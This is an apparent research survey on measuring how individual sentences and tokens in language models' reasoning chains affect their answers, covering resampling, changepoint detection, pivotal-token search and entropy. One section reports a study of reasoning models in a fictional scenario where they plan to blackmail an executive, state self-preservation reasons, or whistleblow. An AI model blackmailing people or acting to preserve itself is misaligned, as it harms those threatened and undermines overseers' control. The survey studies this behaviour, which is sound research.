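All of these tests edit a finished chain that leads to one answer. Agents are harder to test because they take actions, such as running code, and read the results. If a researcher deletes some of an agent's earlier reasoning, the agent may choose a different action and see a different result, which can change its later steps.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on office, programming, security and web tasks. After each action, they removed reasoning from the agent's history but kept its actions and their results. Deleting more reasoning did not always produce a larger reduction in the total input the agent went on to process. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by 44.0% and deleting all of them by 63.6%. A small edit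 can change how many further steps the agent takes, an effect they call trajectory amplification.

Task scores were just as hard to connect to particular pieces of reasoning. On a set of 80 tasks, the unmodified agent scored 62.7 out of 100. Removing the 80% of reasoning blocks that another model found most predictable raised the score to 73.8, but removing all of the reasoning raised it to 71.8, and random deletions raised it to about 68. Every variant gained at least 17 points on the security tasks. The choice of what to delete can therefore explain only part of the improvement. An agent's path also varies between unedited runs, so anyone using such scores to rank reasoning steps should first run the unmodified agent several times to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

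In more controlled experiments, Wang and colleagues fixed the agent's situation at a chosen point and changed only what it could see of its history. Keeping just the latest reasoning preserved the full score of 0.872. Deleting only the latest reasoning lowered it to 0.760, and deleting all reasoning lowered it to 0.675. In a separate case, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its later reasoning made no difference. A step can therefore become less important during a task once its content is stored elsewhere. The same applied to results from the environment. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error again.

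## Resampling the reasoning from each sentence

Deletion tests remove a step but keep later text that the step may have led the model to write. In resampling, the model rewrites everything after a chosen point many times, both with a given sentence and without it, so any difference in the answers includes the sentence's influence on later reasoning. Resampling takes far more compute than deletion, and its results are estimates from samples, so much of the practical difficulty is telling real effects from noise.

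### The Thought Anchors procedure

The counterfactual importance of Bogdan and colleagues is the best-developed version. For a sentence S in a finished chain, the procedure is:

1. Keep everything before S as a prefix and generate 100 rollouts. Each one starts with a new sentence, T, where S used to be.
2. Add S to the prefix and generate another 100 rollouts.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 1 in which T means much the same as S.
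4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers in the remaining rollouts from step 1 and the answers in step 2.

The rollouts that follow one sentence can also serve as the "before" rollouts for the next, so a 4,208-token chain of 144 sentences takes about 14,500 rollouts. If rollouts average half the chain's length, or about 2,100 tokens, ranking its sentences means generating some 30 million tokens.

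The filter in step 3 matters because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. The two sets of rollouts are then alike, and the divergence is close to zero however much the answer relies on the sentence. Bogdan and colleagues compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity between T and S is below 0.8 (identical lists score 1). Since 0.8 was the median in their data, about half of all replacements pass. The share is higher for plans and expressions of doubt, which often have different replacements, than for calculations, which tend to come back in much the same form.

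Anyone who repeats the procedure also has to handle zero counts, because KL divergence is infinite if an answer appears without S but never with it. This happens often with 100 rollouts. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the choice of constant can change the ranking. Suppose 10% of rollouts without S give a wrong answer and none of the 100 rollouts with S do. Adding 1 to both the right and wrong answer counts with S gives a divergence of about 0.15, while adding 0.01 gives about 0.60.

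Noise also pushes the score up, because KL divergence can't be negative. If a question has five plausible answers, two samples of 100 rollouts from the same distribution will differ by about 0.04 nats on average. If the filter leaves only 10 rollouts in one of the samples, the average difference rises to about 0.2 nats. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about 10 different replacements remain.

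### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on 10 competition math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, 20 in total. They ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function.

They also measured importance by forcing the model to answer 100 times after each sentence, and found that calculations had the largest average effect. But planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, ranked above calculations and recalled facts in counterfactual importance.

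In one chain, the two measures assign importance to different sentences. The problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first settles on 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count. Accuracy across rollouts declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. The calculations that follow do change the forced answer, but resampling assigns them little importance because the model almost always writes them once it has proposed the conversion.

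The replacements for sentence 13 also show why the filter is needed. In one rollout, the model began writing the first digit in binary and reached a wrong answer. In another, it again proposed converting to decimal and got the problem right. Counting the second rollout as a case without sentence 13 would understate the sentence's importance.

Noise probably doesn't explain the low ranking of calculations. They have the fewest different replacements, so noise should inflate their scores the most. The filter is a more serious concern. An embedding model probably produces almost identical embeddings for "6×65536=393216" and the same line with a wrong product, so the filter may discard the replacements that would show the effect of an arithmetic error. The low ranking therefore applies more clearly to replacing a calculation with a different kind of sentence than to getting the calculation wrong.

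The evidence is also narrow. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave a similar ranking, but on the same 10 questions. Choosing problems that the model solves about half the time makes effects easier to detect, but rankings on easy problems could differ.

The same rollouts can show how sentences affect each other. Bogdan and colleagues pick a later sentence and compare how often a similar one appears with S and without it. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in printed page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of a step-by-step recheck by 0.32. Adding up the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. These are total effects, which may pass through other sentences in between. Wei and colleagues consider this a drawback of resampling because their own method aims to measure how each part of a chain affects a specific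 later step. They also criticize the amount of compute resampling takes.

### Ideas that come back

After a researcher replaces a sentence, the model may well arrive at the same idea again a few sentences later, because the question and the earlier reasoning that led to it are still in the prefix. Reasoning models also correct their own mistakes, which can restore something the researcher removed.

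As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time if it thinks of converting to decimal and 20% of the time if it never does. Suppose also that when a researcher replaces the sentence proposing the conversion, the model still thinks of it later in 80% of rollouts. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Replacing the sentence lowers accuracy by only 14 percentage points, even though never thinking of the conversion lowers it by 70.

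Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 14 points are the effect of writing the idea at that moment, and the 70 points are how much the answer depends on the idea appearing at all. Macar and colleagues developed two measures of this dependence.

The first, resilience, counts how many times a researcher has to remove an idea before it stops reappearing. The algorithm resamples from the sentence and finds the sentence in the new text most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the algorithm adds one to the count and resamples again from where the idea reappeared. It stops when no sentence passes the threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

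The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++ = KL(answers when nothing from S onward resembles S ‖ answers when S is present)

In the example above, it would compare 0.20 with 0.90. It would also rely on only about 20 of the 100 rollouts, and on even fewer for the ideas that return most often.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to four large reasoning models in the fictional blackmail scenario, with 20 chains per model and 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence, but counterfactual++ importance differed by type and was highest for planning sentences. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and had very little effect.

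However, the measure itself may account for some of planning's high score. A typical planning sentence in these chains proposes emailing an executive to threaten him with exposure. A rollout without a similar sentence is unlikely to end in blackmail, because the model would normally have to write something like it to carry out the blackmail. More generally, the rollouts in which an idea never reappears are not a random sample. They may be shorter, or may have taken a different direction for unrelated reasons that also affect the outcome. Counterfactual++ importance is therefore best read alongside the ordinary score, as an upper estimate of what an idea contributes.

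### Replacements the model would write itself

The replacements in these methods are on-policy, because the model generates them from the same prefix. Most of the corruption tests in the previous section used off-policy text. Macar and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative.

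The off-policy sentences were of three kinds: handwritten, taken from other models' chains, or written by the same model in a different context. The on-policy sentences came from sampling a batch of candidates from the model at the chosen point and keeping those with the intended meaning. The off-policy insertions mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy insertions had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior completely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

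Macar and colleagues also checked whether each insertion affected the text immediately around it. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no such effect, both in this experiment and in a parallel one on math problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
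| Resampled at that point (on-policy) | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored off-policy sentences at least about twice as often as on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that the model ignores or overwrites such text because it treats it as irrelevant or not its own. But the advantage of on-policy text is smaller than these rates imply. In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the model's plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the others. Most of the remaining difference came from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and carried on as before.

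The order was reversed on math problems, where the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than changes to a strategy do. The comparison also varies the content of the sentences. A sentence sampled in context, such as "However, that's speculative," responds to the point the model has just made, while "But I'm not sure" could follow almost any point. Part of the larger effect of on-policy sentences in the decision scenarios may therefore come from their more specific objections.

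If a handwritten edit in a corruption test leaves a model's decision unchanged, that is weak evidence that the original reasoning was unimportant. The same kind of edit may be adequate in a math problem. Checking whether the model responds to the edit in its next sentence is an easy safeguard.

### Choosing the number of rollouts

A step's measured effect is the difference between two estimated probabilities, and both contain sampling error. If the true probability is p and each estimate uses n rollouts, the 95% margin on the difference is

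margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At a probability of 0.5, the margin is about 0.14 with 100 rollouts per prefix and 0.20 with 50. At 0.9, the margins shrink to 0.08 and 0.12.

The margin alone isn't enough to choose n. If a step's true effect is exactly as large as the margin, the estimate will fall below it about half the time, and the test will miss the step. To detect an effect of size d in 80% of cases, a researcher needs

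n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The table applies this at a probability of 0.5, where the requirement is highest.

| Smallest effect to detect | Rollouts per prefix | Rollouts for a 144-sentence chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44 | 6,400 |
| 0.20 | 98 | 14,200 |
| 0.10 | 392 | 57,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 227,000 |

So the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used can reliably detect a change of 0.20 between neighboring sentences, but not one of 0.10.

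Most single steps have smaller effects than that. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, estimated the chance of a correct answer along chains from three reasoning models on five math benchmarks. With 16 rollouts per prefix, they could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighboring prefixes from noise. In one chain from Qwen3-14B, the chance of success fell clearly overall, from 0.89 to 0.19, but no single step showed a statistically clear drop. The average change per step was about −0.05, which would take around 1,600 rollouts per prefix to detect. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each prefix with the start of the chain and look for the first point where the chance of success has clearly fallen by a set proportion. That point shows roughly when the chain went wrong, though several earlier steps may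 have contributed.

Testing every step of a long chain also produces false positives. With 300 steps and a 5% significance level, about 15 steps will pass the test by chance even if none of them has any effect. Errors also affect neighboring steps together, because the estimate after one step is also the estimate before the next. If that estimate is too high, the first step looks helpful and the second looks harmful. A sharp rise followed immediately by an equal fall is therefore a common sign of noise.

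The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each step as the number of tests grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction does this by limiting the expected share of false positives among the steps that pass. But with 50 rollouts per prefix, it also misses most real effects. In simulations by Du and colleagues, it had at most a 4.8% chance of detecting a change of 0.2.

The semantic filter reduces the usable sample further. Du and colleagues object that when the model is nearly certain to write a step, almost no replacements differ from it, so the score becomes very noisy. If the model writes the same thing 98% of the time, 100 rollouts contain about two different alternatives, and collecting 50 would take 2,500 rollouts. They also object to KL-based scores, for the reasons given earlier. They propose a score called advantage instead, which needs no filter and tracks a single outcome.

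### Finding jumps in the value curve

Plotting the probability of the final answer at each prefix gives a value curve for the whole chain. Du and colleagues assume that this curve is mostly flat, with occasional jumps. All the prefixes on a flat stretch then have the same probability, so their rollouts can be pooled. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each provides 1,250 rollouts, which reduces the margin of error to about 0.04 when comparing two such stretches, from 0.20 when comparing two single prefixes.

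Their method has four stages:

1. Generate 50 rollouts at each prefix and count how many reach the original answer.
2. Divide the curve into flat segments with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which finds the division with the lowest total cost.
3. For each boundary, estimate the size of the jump from the two neighboring segments. Keep it only if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 in either direction.
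4. Discard the boundary if the data can't place it at a single step.

The cost of a segment measures how badly one probability fits all its rollouts. If K of its N rollouts reach the answer and p = K/N, then

cost = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Each boundary adds a fixed penalty, usually 6. Suppose the answer probability is 0.5 for ten prefixes and then 0.7 for ten more, with the counts matching those rates exactly. Fitting all 1,000 rollouts as one segment gives a negative log-likelihood of 673. Fitting two segments gives a total of 652, a reduction of 21, which is well above the penalty. With a single prefix on each side, the reduction would be only 2.1, and the algorithm would not add a boundary. Du and colleagues set the penalty by simulating flat curves and requiring that no more than 2% of them receive any boundary.

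The next table compares the method with testing each step separately, on simulated curves whose true jumps are known. Both methods require evidence of a change larger than 0.1. The ranges cover four model configurations.

| | Separate tests | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curves with at least one false label | 14–25% | under 0.04% |
| Jumps of 0.15 found | 18–19% | 46–54% |
| Jumps of 0.20 found | 38–42% | 73–77% |
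| Jumps of 0.30 found | 81–82% | 96% |

The simulated curves fit the method's assumption perfectly, which gives it an advantage, so Du and colleagues also tested it on real chains. They split each prefix's rollouts into two halves, selected steps using one half, and checked them with the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected by changepoint detection passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those selected by separate tests. The effects found by separate tests also shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size on the second half. The largest effects picked out in any chain are likely to shrink in the same way, so it is better to re-estimate them with fresh rollouts before reporting them.

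Replication doesn't prove that a single step was responsible, though. If the probability climbs steadily over five steps, the method still labels one of them consequential 81% of the time, and the label may replicate well because the climb is real. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of their value curves contain such a climb when the outcome is the model's own answer, with the highest share in thinking mode. The method also doesn't count changes that last only one step, but these were rare.

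Pooling can also work across chains. Macar and colleagues, in their study of résumé screening, generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, took a single rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over clusters of similar sentences. This gives a good estimate of the average effect of a kind of sentence, such as remarks that a candidate is overqualified, but it can't rank the sentences within a single chain.

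### Which steps move the value

Du and colleagues applied changepoint detection to three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 180 math problems 10 times with thinking mode off, which shortened the chains. The smallest model also answered half of the problems with thinking mode on, and these chains often ran to hundreds of steps.

Consequential steps were rare. In the two sets of chains used for testing, they made up 1.8% and 2.3% of the smallest model's steps with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on. At 0.5%, a chain of 300 steps would contain one or two. Testing each step separately at the 5% level would also produce about 15 false positives in that chain, which helps explain why only about 10% of the steps selected this way with thinking on passed the second test.

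The true shares are probably higher, because the method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15. The final stage also discards about a quarter of the boundaries with large enough jumps because it can't tie them to one step. The median jump among the labeled steps was about 0.31, so the labels mostly mark large changes.

Du and colleagues used nearly the same sentence types as Bogdan and colleagues. In correct answers with thinking off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. With thinking on, expressions of uncertainty and calculations were the most likely. In incorrect answers, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. Du and colleagues take this to mean that, with thinking off, the model often invents a wrong answer at the end that its earlier steps didn't lead to.

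Both studies therefore find that moments of doubt and backtracking matter more than most other text. They disagree about self-checks and about calculations, which Bogdan and colleagues ranked low. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Du and colleagues use longer, paragraph-like steps, which can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out. They report how often a type of step passes a threshold, whereas Bogdan and colleagues report an average score. Without a semantic filter, a calculation's measured importance also includes the benefit of avoiding slips that the model sometimes makes.

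Whether a step is consequential depends on the problem as well as the type of step. On AIME, the hardest set, nearly every chain had at least one consequential step. Such steps were less common on GSM8K and MATH-500, where the model's answer is often settled from the start. On GSM8K with thinking on, the consequential steps were mainly ones that led to wrong answers. A ranking of steps for an easy problem that the model got right may therefore be almost entirely noise. Before computing a full ranking, it is worth sampling about 50 answers from the prompt alone. If nearly all of them agree, individual steps have little effect on the answer.

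### When the value is high from the first step

Du and colleagues also classified whole curves using the probability of a correct answer. They call a step's value high if they can be confident that it exceeds 0.5, which takes at least 32 correct answers in 50 rollouts. Turning thinking on raised the share of chains with a high value at every step from 24% to 61%, and going from the smallest model to the largest raised it from 25% to 39%. Almost all the increase came from chains whose value had never been high. They conclude that scale and thinking improve accuracy mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before its response begins, and that chains recovering partway through contribute little.

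The thinking figure excludes chains of more than 600 steps, which made up 19% of the total and probably included many of the hardest problems. Even if none of those chains had been high throughout, the share would still be about 49%, so the pattern holds.

The interpretation is less secure because the value at the first step is the chance of a correct answer after the model has written all of its reasoning. A value of 0.95 could mean that the model can already give the correct answer without that reasoning, or that it can't yet but reliably works it out over the next 300 steps, as in the earlier Boolean example. Forcing an answer at the start of the same chains would separate the two cases. If the forced answers were mostly wrong while the value was high, the model would be reaching the correct answer through the written reasoning.

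Wrong answers develop differently. With thinking off, only 1% to 3% of incorrect chains were likely to reach their wrong answer from the first step onward, compared with 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of incorrect chains, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. With thinking off, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones. Changepoint detection is therefore least suited to the long, mistaken chains that a researcher might most want to diagnose. For those chains, measuring the total change since the start, as Xiong and colleagues do, is more dependable than naming one step as the cause.

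## Finding single tokens that change the answer

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer without showing which of its words did so. Sentences averaged about 29 tokens in the chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied, and the change might come from a single digit or from the word that opened a new line of thought. Resampling from points inside the sentence can locate the change. It also avoids having to decide how similar two sentences must be to count as the same, because two tokens either match or don't. But a chain has far more tokens than sentences, so there are many more points to test.

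### Sampling the alternatives at each position

Bigelow and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They were looking for forking tokens, where a different but still probable token leads to a different answer. Their procedure was:

1. Generate one response and record the ten most probable tokens at each position.
2. At each position, try every recorded token with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 continuations from each.
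3. Have a second language model extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Average the answers at each position, giving each token's continuations a weight equal to the token's probability.

Their formula also weights each continuation by its probability. A plain count is safer, because sampling already favors probable continuations and weighting them would count their probability twice.

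One of their questions asked GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress. The model wrote "Mia" and then gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara, while "Robin" would have led to the correct one, Robin Tunney. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model writes "Mia" 60% of the time and "Robin" the other 40%, and that it answers Mia Sara in 90% of continuations after "Mia" and 10% after "Robin". Before either word, the probability of Mia Sara is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Writing "Mia" raises it to 0.90, an advantage of 0.32, but the difference between the two words is 0.80. Dividing 0.32 by 1 − 0.6 also gives 0.80, so a researcher can apply to tokens the formula that Du and colleagues derived but didn't test on steps.

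Bigelow and colleagues found forks automatically by measuring how far the answer distribution at each position had moved from the distribution at the start. They fitted this curve with straight segments and accepted a break when a model with at least one break was nine times as probable as a model with none. Across seven tasks with 30 questions each, the share of responses with a break ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names. Some forks were at punctuation, as in one word problem where the most likely answer was $3,528 after an opening parenthesis and $504 after a different token in its place.

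A break in the curve can reveal only forks where the model's actual choice mattered. Bigelow and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that the model would finish a response without sampling any token that drastically shifts the answers, roughly as much as a change from 50–50 to 92–8. This chance averaged between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task. It can be low even if each such token is improbable, because the risk accumulates over the response. These figures come from short answers by GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model.

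### What the search costs

The table extends the earlier estimate for a 4,208-token chain, again with 100 rollouts at each position and about 2,100 tokens per rollout.

| Where to resample | Positions | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 4,208 | 885 million |
| At every sentence | 144 | 30 million |
| At 15 evenly spaced points | 15 | 3.2 million |
| By halving, following one jump | about 12 | 2.5 million |

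Sampling each alternative token separately, as in *Forking Paths*, costs more again. The short GPT-3.5 responses took about a million tokens each.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the compute needed by pooling answers between detected forks, much as Du and colleagues did between jumps. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, a smoothed curve from 5 rollouts per token was on average about as accurate as an unsmoothed curve from 110 rollouts per token. Sampling 5 rollouts at every token of the example chain would mean generating 44 million tokens.

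But that average mostly reflects the flat stretches, which make up most of a curve. Smoothing didn't help near forks that moved the distribution by 0.15 or more, and it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts near the largest ones. The error near forks more than doubled when Bigelow and colleagues resampled every 16 tokens instead of every 4. They tested only one reasoning model and resampled it only by sentence, so it isn't clear how much smoothing would save in a token-level search of a long chain.

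### Searching by halving

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a much cheaper method called pivotal token search. It uses the success rate, which is the share of rollouts from a given point that reach the correct answer:

1. Estimate the success rate before and after a stretch of text.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a chosen threshold, discard the stretch.
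3. Otherwise, split the stretch in half and repeat with each half, down to single tokens.

Any single token that still changes the success rate by more than the threshold is pivotal. Narrowing 4,208 tokens down to one takes about 12 halvings. Each halving takes 100 rollouts, so together they generate about 2.5 million tokens, and estimating the success rate at the start takes another 0.4 million. Each additional jump requires generating more tokens.

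The Phi-4 technical report gives an example from a GPT-4o math solution, with the success rate measured from 529 rollouts after each token. The rate started at 0.31. It rose sharply after "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and fell again after "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12. Many other tokens were also improbable but had little effect. The Phi-4 team used pivotal tokens as training data to teach the model to prefer one token over another at the same point. They searched for these tokens only on questions with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions.

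Halving misses jumps that cancel out. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 at token 900, falls back to 0.5 at token 1,700 and reaches 1 at token 3,000. The rate is 0.5 at both ends of the first half, so the search discards that half and finds only the last jump. It also returns nothing for a gradual climb in which no single token changes the rate by more than the threshold. According to the report, the search returns only pivotal tokens, and it finds all of them if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction. The first claim assumes exact success rates. Sampling error in estimated rates can make the search continue in the wrong half, so each token it returns is worth testing with fresh rollouts.

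The success rate often falls as well as rises along a chain. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated the success rate, which they call the potential, from 128 rollouts at each of about 15 points along chains from six models on AIME problems. Only 15% to 45% of the chains that ended correctly had a success rate that they classified as monotonic, meaning without a substantial drop. They found sharp drops, or tangents, in 5% to 41% of these chains and sharp rises in 36% to 62%.

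Sampling error probably accounts for some of the apparent drops. If a drop of 0.1 between neighboring points disqualifies a curve, about half of all perfectly flat curves at a success rate of 0.5 would be disqualified by chance. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the large drops. In one chain, using an inequality that gave too loose a bound lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, which recovered when the model identified a symmetry in the problem.

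Bachmann and colleagues also found chains whose success rate stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed correctly. These late jumps occurred in 20% of correct chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in none from Qwen3-32B. A halving search would correctly label the guessed answer as pivotal, but we would learn nothing useful about the reasoning before it.

A combined search avoids most of these problems. A researcher can measure the success rate at every sentence, which takes 30 million tokens, and then run a binary search only within the sentences where the rate changes. Finding one token among 29 requires testing about five more positions, or roughly a million tokens per sentence. The search would still miss jumps that cancel out within a single sentence.

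### Tokens that come before a failure

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point after which an incorrect chain of thought almost never recovers. They ran 64 rollouts from every token of incorrect chains by a Llama model. A critical token is the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In one example, no rollout succeeded after the model wrote "owed", but making it choose another word, such as "paid", greatly raised the success rate.

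Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of 200 chains. This was nearly guaranteed, because a model's success rate is usually close to zero once it has written a wrong answer. Replacing the token gives better evidence. When they made the model choose a different token at that position, about 30% of single rollouts succeeded, and more than 90% of the chains had at least one success in 64 rollouts.

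In 65% of chains on GSM8K and 87% on MATH, the critical token wasn't the error that human annotators marked. On MATH, the critical token came before the marked error more often than after it.

The definition can also miss the token that did most of the damage. If the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.03 at one token and from 0.03 to zero at the next, the second is the critical token. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for the drop itself. They also run 64 rollouts from every token, but count a token as a cliff if

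drop in success rate > 0.1 + 1.645 × standard error

In practice, this requires a drop of 0.18 to 0.24. Ko and colleagues tested seven models on 230 math problems, with Qwen3's thinking mode off. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 per response, even though they stopped early when a response looked unpromising.

They then restarted incorrect responses just before or just after the first cliff token, using new rollouts. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, 60% of rollouts from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. Because the rollouts were new, noise in the original search can't explain the gap. A cliff doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since 32% of the 358 responses with at least one cliff still ended correctly. In one of these, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then recovered to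 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected a calculation. Neither cliff was at the miscalculated number.

### What a token's probability can rule out

Measuring success rates is expensive, so many researchers use the model's uncertainty about the next token as a substitute. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(token) × ln p(token)

Entropy is zero if the model is certain what comes next and higher if several tokens are plausible. It has a limited connection to a token's effect on the answer. The limit on a step's advantage applies to tokens too, so a token that the model writes with probability π can raise or lower the success rate by at most 1 − π. Someone looking for changes of at least 0.2 can skip every token with a probability above 0.8, as long as the probabilities come from the same sampling settings as the rollouts.

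This limit casts doubt on some of the cliffs that Ko and colleagues report. They call a cliff deterministic if the token was the model's top choice and the entropy was below 0.056, which implies a probability above 0.99. These made up 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But a token that probable can't lower the success rate by more than 0.01, and the test requires a drop of at least 0.18, so the measured drops must come from sampling error or from inconsistency in how the software restarts the model. When the success rate is near 0.5, a token that leaves it unchanged still passes the test about 0.3% of the time, which is enough to produce many false cliffs in long responses. Ko and colleagues also found that training a model to avoid deterministic cliffs helped less than training it to avoid the others, as one would expect if most deterministic cliffs were noise.

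A token can have high entropy without affecting the answer. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" and continues the same way after both, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but the choice doesn't change the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used to plan the reasoning. Many of the rest only vary the phrasing.

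*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for using entropy to find pivotal tokens. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages, and the paper calls high-entropy tokens forks. Lowering the sampling temperature at all high-entropy positions at once hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere. When reinforcement learning used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than when it was trained on all tokens.

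Both experiments show that high-entropy positions matter as a group, for exploration and for learning. Neither tested whether changing one token in one chain changes the answer, so they don't support ranking the tokens of a particular chain by entropy. Entropy is more useful for choosing which tokens to skip. Skipping the half with almost no entropy would cut the 885 million tokens in an exhaustive search by about half. The only pivotal tokens this could miss are the very rare ones sampled when the model was almost certain to produce a different token.

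Entropy is less useful for choosing which text to keep. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which six models answered from shortened versions of their chains. Keeping the sentences with the lowest or highest entropy was generally no better than keeping random ones. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, with at least half the chain removed, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy, low-entropy selection 40% to 79%, and high-entropy selection 60% to 89%.

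When the researchers selected single tokens instead, keeping the low-entropy ones worked better than keeping random ones, but only on math problems. They traced this to numbers, which often have low entropy because the context allows few possibilities. As in the earlier Boolean example, text the model is almost certain to write can still be necessary, so low entropy doesn't make a token safe to cut.

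### Information peaks and paraphrased questions

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, propose a different signal, mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. They estimated it between the model's hidden state at each token and its hidden state when reading the correct answer. The estimate peaked sharply at 0.5% to 5% of tokens. When they converted the hidden states at these peaks into words, the most common included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

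To test whether these words matter, Qian and colleagues set the words' probability to zero throughout generation. Accuracy on math benchmarks fell significantly, while banning the same number of other tokens chosen at random had little effect. But random tokens are likely to be rarer than "So" and "Wait", so banning them would interfere with less of the text. Because the ban applies everywhere in a chain, it shows that a model needs some way of pausing and reconsidering, but not that any particular "Wait" changed an answer. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

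Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, look for critical tokens by putting the original reasoning after a paraphrased question and flagging each position where the model's top prediction no longer matches the token in the chain. This takes one forward pass per paraphrase and no rollouts. In 100 incorrect GSM8K chains, replacing the flagged tokens improved accuracy more than replacing random ones. But most random tokens have no plausible alternative, so any method that finds uncertain positions might pass this test. Comparing the flagged tokens with equally uncertain ones would show whether paraphrasing adds anything.

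### One word or a different sentence

Even when the measurement is sound, a token that changes the answer may only mark the start of a different sentence. For example, in an informal 2026 experiment with a Qwen3 reasoning model, the experimenter resampled 20 times at each token of a chain of thought on a multiple-choice anatomy question. The success rate jumped from about 30% to about 80% as the model wrote that a structure was "anterior and lateral to this muscle." The word "anterior" had a probability of only 14% when the model wrote it.

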